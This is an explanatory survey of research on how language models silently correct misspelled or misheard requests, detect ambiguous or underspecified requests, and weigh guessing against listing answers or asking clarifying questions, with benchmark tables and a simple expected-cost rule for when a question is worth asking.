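### Silent correction by language models

A language model does something similar implicitly. It has learned from training which words are likely in a context and, to some extent, how people misspell them, so it has no separate table of typing errors. It settles on a reading while it processes the message, and the user normally sees only the reply, not how likely each reading was.

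Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the newest of them Gemma 4 31B, recover the meaning of damaged questions. They scrambled letters, deleted or replaced words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, then replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a run on the undamaged question. These replacements mattered most at the damaged words in early layers, then at intact words in later layers, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. The repair is therefore spread over the whole calculation, and the model never writes out a corrected question that someone could check.

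Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state after the first layer, whether the model would answer a damaged question wrongly. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 10% of questions it rated riskiest contained 2.6 times as many failures as a random 10% would. A developer could use the classifier to decide which requests to check. But every test question had one right answer, so the classifier predicts failed repairs and may not detect a word with two plausible readings.

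When a model repairs a request, it may interpret it as something people more commonly say. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, all older OpenAI models, often read implausible sentences as plausible ones while doing a second task, though they understood many of the same sentences correctly without it.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG*, call the equivalent fault in spelling correction *over-correction*. In one case, a user asked about a man's "remarried wife" and misspelled his name. The language model fixed the name but also changed "remarried wife" to "ex-wife", which is a more common phrase but refers to a different person. In another case, a user typed a wrong character with the same sound in the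 name of Hunan Normal University, and the model changed the name to that of a university that doesn't exist.

Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B web page titles, similar past questions and encyclopedia entries, in effect improving its prior estimate of what the user meant. They also trained it with rewards for exact corrections and penalties for changes that moved the text further from the right version. In questions from a commercial service, 16.1% of characters were initially wrong. The model alone reduced this only to 15.4%, the extra information brought it to 12.5%, and the training brought it to 9.0%. But about 90% of the test questions contained an error, so the results give little evidence of how often the system would damage a correct question.

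Replacing a word without telling the user is called *silent correction*. It saves time when there is only one plausible word, as with a misspelled "Tuesday". When there is more than one, the risk depends on whether the user can spot the choice in time. Someone who asked about fasting and gets an answer about hunting will notice at once. But if the assistant takes "Jon" to mean John, sends him the message and replies "Sent", the user has no reason to suspect a mistake. Replying "Sent to John" would reveal the choice, but only after the message had gone. Showing the full name before sending would let the user stop a wrong message without having to answer a question every time.

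### Training a model when to guess

The Jais team wanted its model to answer the intended question when it could work out what that was, and to ask when it couldn't. The team built training data for both situations but carried out only half of the plan.

For the first behaviour, native speakers wrote 1,392 prompts. Of these, 893 contained misspellings or false premises, and the rest posed moral or practical dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B generated variations and answered them. Three other models judged whether each answer had recovered the intended question, and removed 14.5% of the answers. That left 5,131 examples, and a manual check of 100 found 97 correct. The team included all 5,131 in the final training stage, where they made up 0.007% of the text.

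For the second behaviour, Gemma 4 31B wrote requests containing a misspelling with several plausible corrections, half in English and half in Arabic. The requests included similar names, stock tickers, version numbers and technical terms. The team excluded obvious errors such as "teh" and kept 10,000 prompts. Each was labelled with the intended word, the alternatives and whether an assistant should ask for clarification. The same model then answered every prompt twice, once with written reasoning and once without. It was told to assume the most likely reading when that was safe and to ask when a guess could make the answer unhelpful.

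The team left these 10,000 prompts out of the final training. *Jais 3* explains that the final model "no longer showed this weakness", but gives no test result. This is plausible because the newer models started from a much stronger base. It is still unclear how often Jais 3 asks about a word like "Duba", and whether it asks in the right cases. The instruction doesn't define "safe" either. What counts as safe depends on the harm of a wrong guess compared with the inconvenience of a question.

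### Misheard words

When a user speaks, the speech recogniser can add errors of its own. It usually passes on a single transcript, so an assistant may receive "Jan" with no sign that "John" was almost as likely. The wrong words also tend to look normal. In a test of eleven dictation systems (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Word Error Rate*), near misses such as "request" for "requests", together with numbers in the wrong format, made up a third to a half of all wrong English words.

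Names are a weak point because the rest of a sentence often gives few clues to which name is right. Every system that Mansoor and colleagues tested was less accurate on names than on other words, by 0.6 to 9.7 percentage points. Only the largest gap, for Deepgram, was clearly more than chance, and all the English messages came from one speaker. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so a system can get many of them wrong and still have a low overall error rate.

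The problem looks much worse when people say unusual names in very short sentences. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, had 78 people say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. On average, 15 speech models got the name wrong 44% of the time. One wrote "Font" as "Bont", an error that could send a taxi to the wrong place. When the researchers gave the full list of 29 names to the models that accept written instructions, average accuracy was still only 76%. A contact list should therefore help an assistant with "John" and "Jan", but it won't be enough if the recogniser can't tell the sounds apart.

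A speech recogniser can be highly confident in a wrong word, so its confidence score is a poor guide to when it needs help. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained small detectors on the recogniser's internal states. On recordings of financial calls, the detectors found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence measure with the same rate of false alarms. For accented English, the figures were 39% and 13%.

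The detectors also distinguish between causes of error. If noise drowned out a word, the system asks the user to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the recogniser couldn't identify the word, as with a rare name, it asks for the spelling or another clarification. In tests where GPT-5.2 played the users and a synthetic voice spoke their replies, up to three rounds of questions reduced the share of wrong words from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy calls, and from 6.1% to 4.7% for speakers with Indian accents. When the synthetic voice kept the original speaker's accent, the share for speakers with Indian accents fell only to 5.2%. On clear read speech, asking questions worked no better than letting a language model correct the transcript on its own.

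### Asking only about the misheard part

Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a system that interrupts a speaker to ask about only the part it probably misheard, so the speaker doesn't have to repeat the whole sentence. They trained it on conversations recorded with both a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. By comparing the two transcripts, it learned where a clearer recording would change the transcript.

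In one meeting, a speaker said "Leave out the number buttons, I guess", but the recogniser wrote "We have the number buttons, I guess". Both are plausible remarks, with opposite meanings. The system flagged "We have" and asked, "What did you say before 'the number'?" The reply was "Leave out", and a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, inserted it into the sentence. The model can change only the words that the question was about.

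| Recordings | Wrong words before | Errors removed, synthetic replies | Errors removed, close-microphone replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 64% | 18% | 13% |

In comparison, a language model that chose among the recogniser's five best transcripts without asking questions removed only 6% and 5% of the errors. Parashar and colleagues measured the burden of questions on the speaker as the number of interruptions per minute plus a small amount for each repeated word. The results in the table needed a burden of about 6 per minute for the meetings and 7 for the dinner parties, or roughly five interruptions a minute. Even with that many interruptions, more than half of the dinner-party words were still wrong. Few people would put up with so many interruptions in conversation, though they might accept one question about a short command.

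The system misses more errors when it interrupts less. When it was set so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were wrong, it found about a third of the wrong tokens in the meetings and half of those at the dinner parties. When it was set so that only half of the flagged tokens were wrong, it found 62% and 80%.

A false alarm can introduce an error into a correct transcript. In one case, the transcript read "There something like that", which was ungrammatical but was what the speaker had said. The system asked about it anyway, the recogniser heard the reply as "There's something like that", and the system wrongly changed the transcript. In another, the system asked about a repeated "menu", the reply was "Menu", and the language model deleted the word. Genuine errors also sometimes remained after the question, either because the recogniser misheard the reply or because the language model inserted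 a correctly heard reply wrongly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each failure happens. All the replies were simulated, and real people might paraphrase or correct only part of the phrase. Parashar and colleagues recommend that a finished product mark the words it has corrected, since the language model can insert words nobody said.

Repeating a word also doesn't always help. The system deliberately ignores errors that would remain in a clear recording, including confusion between words that sound alike. If a user has contacts called John and Jon, saying the name again gives the assistant no new information. It has to ask for the spelling or a surname, or show both contacts and let the user choose.

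## How a system recognises that a request is ambiguous

Before an assistant can ask which contact the user means, it has to notice that more than one fits the request. A misspelled word often looks wrong, but an ambiguous request can be correct English, so the system has to find the other meanings without that hint.

### Six kinds of ambiguity

Most research on recognising ambiguity uses factual questions, since annotators can list the correct answer for each meaning. Many studies use AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset based on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. More than half of those questions had several plausible answers. For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA gives a rewritten version for each meaning, with its answer.

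In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sorted ambiguous questions from AmbigQA into six kinds, with a small remainder. The table gives an everyday request for each kind.

| Kind | Request | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When does the pharmacy close? | Today, or on Sunday, when the user plans to go |
| Identity | Call Maria | Either of two contacts with that name |
| Version | Play *Annie* | The film from 1982, 1999 or 2014 |
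| Scope | Turn the heating down | In this room, or in the whole house |
| Wording | Book a table for six | For six people, or for six o'clock |
| Place | When does *MasterChef Junior* start? | The American or the British date |

The unclear appointment in the clinic message is closest to an identity ambiguity, because two calendar entries fit the same description. Su and Cardie also compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. Nearly all the models cited identity more often than people did, and scope much less often. An assistant may therefore be more likely to notice that "Maria" could mean two people than that a heating request doesn't specify how much of the house to heat.

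### Several meanings or a missing detail

"Book a table for six" can mean six people or six o'clock. "Book a table" has only one meaning, but it leaves out the restaurant, the day and the time. Either problem can lead an assistant to do the wrong thing. The assistant can detect multiple meanings by listing and comparing them. Missing details have too many possible values to list, so it has to know which details the task requires.

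Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built a test called VagueBench around this distinction. They started with complete requests from a commercial assistant, such as one to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. One altered version hides the user's intent but keeps the details, so the user asks the assistant to "work on this article" in five bullet points about its economic implications. The other removes most of the details too, leaving "Help me work on this article". In a separate sample of 5,000 real requests, more than half lacked critical information.

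*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions to research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It compares the first and last wordings of 176 questions that users had made more specific after seeing an answer. The first version lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. The questions came from only three junior researchers.

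Missing rules are especially hard to detect because the request looks complete without them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks with complete, ambiguous or missing information about the goal, the context or the rules. They tested versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. When the rules were ambiguous or missing, the task completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that obeyed all the rules fell by 73 points.

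Missing goals, context and rules each lowered success more than ambiguous ones did. However, nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so an agent that stopped to ask about a missing goal usually counted as failing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if agents had received replies, missing goals would have lowered success less than ambiguous ones.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to give the model the request and a definition of ambiguity, then have it judge whether the request is ambiguous and list the possible meanings. This takes only one extra call to the model.

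Models often misjudge whether a request is ambiguous. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that models of that time were bad at identifying ambiguous requests. Giving them worked examples or having them reason step by step helped only slightly and could make them overconfident. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of text questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

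### Sampling several answers

A second method ignores the model's opinion of the question and looks at its answers. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and groups answers that mean the same. It then measures how spread out the groups are, often with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If five of the ten answers to "What is the capital of Georgia?" are Tbilisi and five are Atlanta, H is 1, and the system treats the question as ambiguous.

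Disagreement is a misleading sign, though, as the illustrative cases below show.

| Question | Sampled answers | Do they differ? | Is the question ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi, Atlanta | Yes | Yes |
| Where is the Colosseum? | Rome, Italy, Europe | Yes | No |
| What year did a certain village hall open? | 1911, 1924, 1932 | Yes | No, the model is guessing |
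| Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Scarlett Johansson every time | No | Yes, there are two films |

The Georgia and Colosseum examples come from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a question as ambiguous if some of its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once, so the Colosseum question is not ambiguous.

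One system first uses a small classifier to catch visibly incomplete questions, such as "where is the". For other questions, a language model writes up to ten candidate answers as short statements. A second model estimates, for every pair of statements, whether one supports, contradicts or has no bearing on the other. A final classifier uses these estimates and the question to decide whether the question is ambiguous.

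Invented answers could still make a clear request look ambiguous. A single invented answer tends to contradict all the others, which fills one row and one column of the grid with contradictions, while real ambiguity spreads them across the grid. Lee and colleagues therefore inserted invented answers during training and taught the classifier not to change its decision because of them.

Lee and colleagues measured detection with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant questions and wrongly includes few others. On factual questions with Qwen2.5 14B, an older open model, their system scored 61 out of 100 for ambiguous questions and 86 for clear ones. Entropy scored 50 and 2 because it labelled nearly every question ambiguous.

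The definition can count a request as clear even when it lacks important details. Lee and colleagues count "How should I organize my desk?" as clear because many suggestions can be good at once. By the same reasoning, "recommend a laptop" would be clear, but Zhang and colleagues give it as an example of a request with critical details missing, since a recommendation may be useless without a budget. Lee and colleagues also excluded questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", although much of what people ask an assistant to do depends on their own contacts, calendar and home.

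### Comparing clarified versions

A third method tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance. The system writes several clarified versions of the question, each with one meaning, and samples answers to each. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the question is ambiguous. If they vary just as much within a version, the model probably doesn't know the answer. In terms of entropy:

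ambiguity = H(all answers pooled) − average H(answers to one version)

Suppose one version of the *Jungle Book* question specifies the 1967 film and another the 2016 film. If the model answers Sterling Holloway five times for the first and Scarlett Johansson five times for the second, the pooled entropy is 1 and the entropy within each version is 0, so the ambiguity score is 1. If the model gives the same two names equally often for both films, the pooled entropy and the average entropy within each version are both 1, so the score is 0.

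Comparing the answers to several rewritten versions of a question reveals ambiguity only if the versions cover its different meanings. Chen and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret a question to rewrite it, and may settle on one meaning. Asked to clarify "When did the team win the championship?", it may write five versions about the same team. The answers will then agree, and the system will miss the ambiguity.

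Chen and colleagues avoided this by changing the question with fixed rules that swap a word for a synonym, turn "Who's" into "Who is" or put "Hey so" in front. The system then checks whether these changes, which should not affect the meaning, push the model towards different answers. On text questions, this method and a variant that uses the model's internal signals scored between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for sampling answers to the original question. Even the best score is too low for an assistant to rely on.

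### What counts as a clarification

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give a formal definition. Let W(x) be the set of all correct answers to a question x. For the *Jungle Book* question, it contains Holloway and Johansson. A clarification c must meet two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** c has exactly one correct answer, y.
- **Faithfulness:** y belongs to W(x), so it is also a correct answer to the original question.

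A clarified version of an ambiguous question should have only one answer (uniqueness) and ask about the same thing as the original (faithfulness). If the original question is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", then "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" meets both criteria. "Who voiced the snake in the Disney film?" fails uniqueness because Disney made both the 1967 film and the 2016 remake. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but fails faithfulness because the original question was about the snake.

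A third condition, answer equivalence, treats two clarifications as the same if they lead to the same answer, however they are worded. If every correct answer in W(x) has at least one clarification, the answers match the groups of equivalent clarifications one to one, because clarifications that share an answer belong to the same group. A system can therefore count answers instead of trying to count meanings.

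Faithfulness is meant to preserve the original meaning, but it tests only the answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an unrelated question with the same answer could pass. They consider this unlikely in practice because their system writes each clarification from the original question.

#### Ambiguity for a particular model

Tang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity depends on the model. A model that can answer for only one of the two *Jungle Book* films has no second answer, even though the question is just as ambiguous for the user. They use M(x) for the set of correct answers that a particular model can reach. If M(x) is empty, the model should say that it doesn't know. If it contains one answer, the model should give it, and if it contains two or more, the model should ask the user to clarify.

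Their method, CircleClar, estimates M(x) in a loop. The model lists all plausible answers six times, and the system merges the lists. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. The system keeps the candidate if at least 60% of those answers match it. This test often removes guesses, because the model doesn't return to them reliably, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently.

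On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar with GPT-5.4 mini scored 74 out of 100 for recovering the right set of answers, ten points more than an earlier method based on clarified versions of the question. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69 and the earlier method scored 78. GPT-5.5 scored 68 when asked once to list every plausible answer, so CircleClar's extra calls added only one point.

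The argument makes sense for deciding what a model can usefully do, but is less reassuring for the user. Someone who meant the 1967 film would get Johansson's name and no warning. A model might also recognise both films without being able to name both actors. It should then still ask or mention the other film, but Tang and colleagues leave such cases out of M(x).

Tang and colleagues had to build their own set of questions because some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong. For example, the dataset labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although it is a compound request with two clear parts. It also splits a question about the latest iPhone software into versions for different years. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in the same data that are clear by their definition. If a model answers one of these questions directly, a test based on the original labels will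 wrongly count it as missing an ambiguity.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

Su and Cardie tested whether models that can recognise ambiguity also act on it. They gave ten models from 2025 or earlier 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. In one test, each model judged whether a question was ambiguous. In the other, it was asked to answer the same question, and a second language model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

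Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 55% and GPT-4 recognised 15%. When they had to answer, seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. No model asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. The table shows six of the ten models.

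| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

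Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The second column of figures weakens the claim that they recognise it. GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, so its 80% partly reflects a tendency to answer yes. Averaging each model's two recognition rates gives between 51% and 62% for all ten models, and guessing would give 50%. The models asked few clarifying questions, and not always when they were needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most, did so slightly more often when the user's question was clear.

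Models asked even fewer clarifying questions when they were given retrieved documents. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the share of ambiguous questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages made answers more accurate, but GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions dropped from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several.

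They attribute the gap to training that rewards answers. Human raters prefer replies that look helpful, so a model learns to answer without expressing uncertainty. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The prompts may also explain part of the gap, since one told the model to look for ambiguity and the other told it to answer. *FinInteract* (2026) shows how much the set-up matters. In its interactive test with ambiguous financial questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 99% of cases, though it often failed to commit to an answer after the user replied.

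#### Newer models

Models from 2026 also rarely asked for clarification in tests. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked on 5.1% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions and GLM-5 on 0.9%. On the vaguest requests in VagueBench, GPT-5.4 asked in 10.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. When the request kept its details but hid the user's intent, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.6% of cases. These tests didn't have the models judge whether the same requests were ambiguous, so the results don't show how much ambiguity the models recognise.

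*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversation with a simulated user, played by a language model. It took 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and repeated each one for every possible meaning the user could have in mind, which made 3,649 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5% of them without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8%. A model that picked one meaning per question and always answered it correctly would score 31%. When models guessed wrong, they tended to choose the United States over Britain, a film over a radio programme, and the first win when the user had asked about the second.

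Research agents did little better. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and recorded whether agents asked the user, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing. All three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4, most often showed no sign of noticing. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did fairly well when the ambiguity was easy to spot, but their accuracy fell markedly on harder cases. As the ambiguity became subtler, models more often followed a plausible but wrong line of search without asking.

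Prompting a model to ask more questions does not necessarily help it recognise ambiguity. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B a prompt that encouraged questions, its asking rate on requests with a hidden intent rose from 1.6% to 38.4%. They took this as evidence that the ability was already there but suppressed. However, with the same prompt the model also asked about 42.8% of the complete requests, so it was not telling vague requests from clear ones. It learned the difference only after further training, when it asked about 88% of the requests with a hidden intent and 5% of the complete ones.

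## Choosing between a guess, several answers and a question

When an assistant notices that a request has more than one plausible meaning, it can act on the most likely one, give a result for each, or ask the user which one they meant. Current models rarely ask, though asking isn't always the best choice.

Guessing is the quickest option and needs nothing more from the user. If a user says "play *Annie*" and the assistant starts the 1982 film when they wanted the 2014 version, they can correct it within seconds. Guessing is riskier when the user may not notice the mistake or can't undo it, as when the assistant sends a message to the wrong person.

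Giving several answers works well when each one is short. If a user asks who voiced Kaa in The Jungle Book, "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016" takes hardly longer to read than one actor's name. Most actions don't allow this. For example, an assistant that can't tell whether the user meant John or Jan shouldn't send a private message to both.

A clarifying question can get information that only the user has, such as which appointment to move. But it interrupts the user, delays the result and helps only if the user gives a useful reply.

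### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule weighs the risk of guessing against the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. A right guess costs nothing and a wrong one costs L, so guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average. The assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

In the earlier example of a message to "Jon", the noisy-channel estimate gave John a probability of 0.68. Suppose the user would spend 10 minutes apologising and resending if the message went to the wrong person, and half a minute answering a question. Guessing would then take up 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 minutes of the user's time on average, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant only saves the message as a draft, the user can correct the name in a minute. Guessing would then take up 0.32 minutes on average, less than answering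 a question, so the assistant should fill in "John" without asking.

The probability is the same in both cases, so an assistant can't decide from its confidence alone. Rearranging the rule shows that it should guess only when p is at least 1 − c/L, which is 95% for the sent message and 50% for the draft. A developer can therefore reduce the number of questions by making mistakes less harmful, for instance with a button that lets the user cancel a message within a few seconds of sending it.

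The same reasoning applies to giving several answers. Suppose that in the *Jungle Book* question both films are equally likely, a wrong guess wastes a minute of the user's time, and a clarifying question takes half a minute. Guessing then wastes half a minute on average, the same as asking. Naming both actors is better than either, because reading a second name takes only a few seconds.

In *LHAW*, a study of agents that carry out long tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the principle that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the interruption, delay and lost trust involved in getting it. In practice, these quantities are hard to obtain. Models are poor at judging when a request is ambiguous, and the assistant often can't tell how much a mistake would matter to a particular user.

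#### When the reply is unclear

The rule assumes that the user's reply settles the matter. If the assistant asks "John or Jan?" and the user says "the one from work", that doesn't help if both are colleagues. Let r be the probability that the reply resolves the ambiguity, and assume that otherwise the assistant falls back on its original guess. Asking then costs c + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × L, so it is worthwhile only when

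r × (1 − p) × L > c

When the chance of a useful reply, r, is one half, asking about the sent message still saves 1.6 minutes on average, which is more time than the question takes. If a mistake wasted only 2 minutes, asking would save 0.64 minutes if a useful reply were certain, and would be worthwhile. With r at one half, it would save only 0.32 minutes, less than the question takes.

A partial reply also changes p, and the assistant can apply the rule again. If the reply raises John's probability to 0.9, sending the message on a guess would still lose the user a minute on average, so a second question is worthwhile, but at 0.96 it isn't. A contradictory reply can lower p. Repeating the same question will probably get a similar reply, so the assistant should change the question, for example by showing both contacts with their surnames. If the user can't or won't answer and a mistake would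 be serious, it is safest to leave the message as a draft.

### Giving an answer for each meaning

Listing several answers works only if the user can tell which meaning each one fits. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to write the meaning next to each result. One example is the film database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model writes out each meaning and its database query.

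The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well. On ambiguous requests, the score was the share of valid answers that the model included. On clear requests, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so needless alternatives lowered it. The training data contained only the valid answers, with no written explanations of the different meanings.

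On ambiguous database requests, the trained model gave all the valid answers 74.1% of the time. The rate was 3.8% when the researchers only instructed the same model to list the meanings, and 18.3% for a version with 235 billion parameters. On questions about a passage of text, the trained model found all the answers 61.0% of the time, up from 45.5%. Human annotators judged that about nine in ten of the stated meanings matched the answers given for them.

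The method is weak on clear questions. In the passage test, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers to them were correct, almost exactly the same as before training, so users would often have to pick the right answer out of a list. Saparina and Lapata reasonably argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong choice when safety matters, but they didn't test whether people find the right answer quickly. They limit the list to five meanings and suggest asking the user a question when there are more.

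They also compared their model with ACT, a system that learns to ask clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones, with a similarity of 83.0 against 75.1 for ACT. However, ACT ran on an older model, so this is weak evidence that listing answers works better than asking.

### Training a model to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built AskBench to test whether models obtain missing details before they answer. They took questions with known answers from tests of mathematics, medicine, graduate-level science and general reasoning, then had a language model remove or blur details and list what it had changed. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became "a patient" with chest pain.

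Another model acts as both judge and simulated user. When the tested model asks a question, the simulated user reveals only the details that the question covers. The tested model must give its final answer by the third turn. AskBench has 400 questions with missing details and another 400 in which the user confidently states something false that the model should correct. The table gives results for the first group.

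| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked a needless question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after AskBench training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |

The first two models are from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than half of the questions correctly but rarely obtained all the details, which means many of the removed details can't have been essential. A low figure in the third column therefore doesn't always mean the model should have asked for more details.

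The training used reinforcement learning with a score for every turn:

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asked about nothing on the list of missing details | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them in one turn | 1.0 |
| Gave a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gave a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
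| Was still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This taught a small model to answer more questions correctly than much larger models. But the training material included medical exam questions, and the model's score on complete medical questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%, so some of the improvement may come from better medical knowledge. The scoring also rewards asking for all the missing details in one question, which could burden the user. One AskBench list of missing details has six entries, including a child's exact age, vital signs and diet.

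Training also made the model ask questions when it shouldn't. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, the share it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. All the scores on that set are multiples of one eighth, so it probably had only eight tasks. A second version, trained on the false claims, corrected all of the claims before answering in 89.4% of cases but asked a needless question in 46.3%. It answered correctly less often on that part of the test (54.8%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.0%) or GPT-4.1 (73.0%).

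Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made the user's effort part of the training reward. A simulated user rated the effort of answering each question. Effort was low if the answer was in the original, detailed request and high if the user would have to look something up or investigate. The model gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy, but lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that needed real work. It was also rewarded for completing the task and for following the user's preferences, such as a preference for no questions at all.

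Researchers trained an open model with 36 billion parameters to find the part of a program that needs fixing. Before training, it asked questions in half of the tasks with vague instructions. Afterwards it asked in all of them, but still seldom asked when the instructions were precise. When the researchers left out the penalties, the model increasingly asked questions that took the user effort to answer, including ones it could have settled itself.

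### Scoring the whole conversation

Counting correct answers doesn't show how much trouble the user went to. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore score entire conversations. Each request in their test, RegretBench, has a hidden list of possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five questions. Its reward is

reward = success − cost − penalties

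Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The model loses more points as it produces more text. It also loses points for unhelpful replies and for questions that don't help distinguish the meanings or that come after the meaning is already clear.

*Regret* is the gap between the model's reward and that of a reference strategy that knows the possible meanings and chooses its questions accordingly. Ta and colleagues divide the gap by how much the reference strategy improves on answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 matches the reference, 1 is no better than answering at once, and anything above 1 is worse. These results are for factual questions:

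| Model | Found the right meaning | Average question turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally well, but Scout needed nearly twice as many questions and scored barely better than a model that answers immediately. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved less than half of the possible improvement, though no real assistant has a ready-made list of meanings to work from. K2 Think's very low score comes mostly from the amount of text it produced, so it depends heavily on the penalty that Ta and colleagues set per token.

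Shopping requests were harder because a vague description can fit many products. All three models tested on them had a normalised regret of about 1 or more, so by this measure their questions were not worth asking.

#### Users who reply badly

Ta and colleagues repeated the factual questions with simulated users who were vague or contradicted themselves. With contradictory users, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, yet found the right meaning less often (67% instead of 71%). Its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00, so asking no longer gave it any advantage, as the cost rule predicts when r is low. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate stayed at about 77%, but it needed 2.5 questions instead of 1.6.

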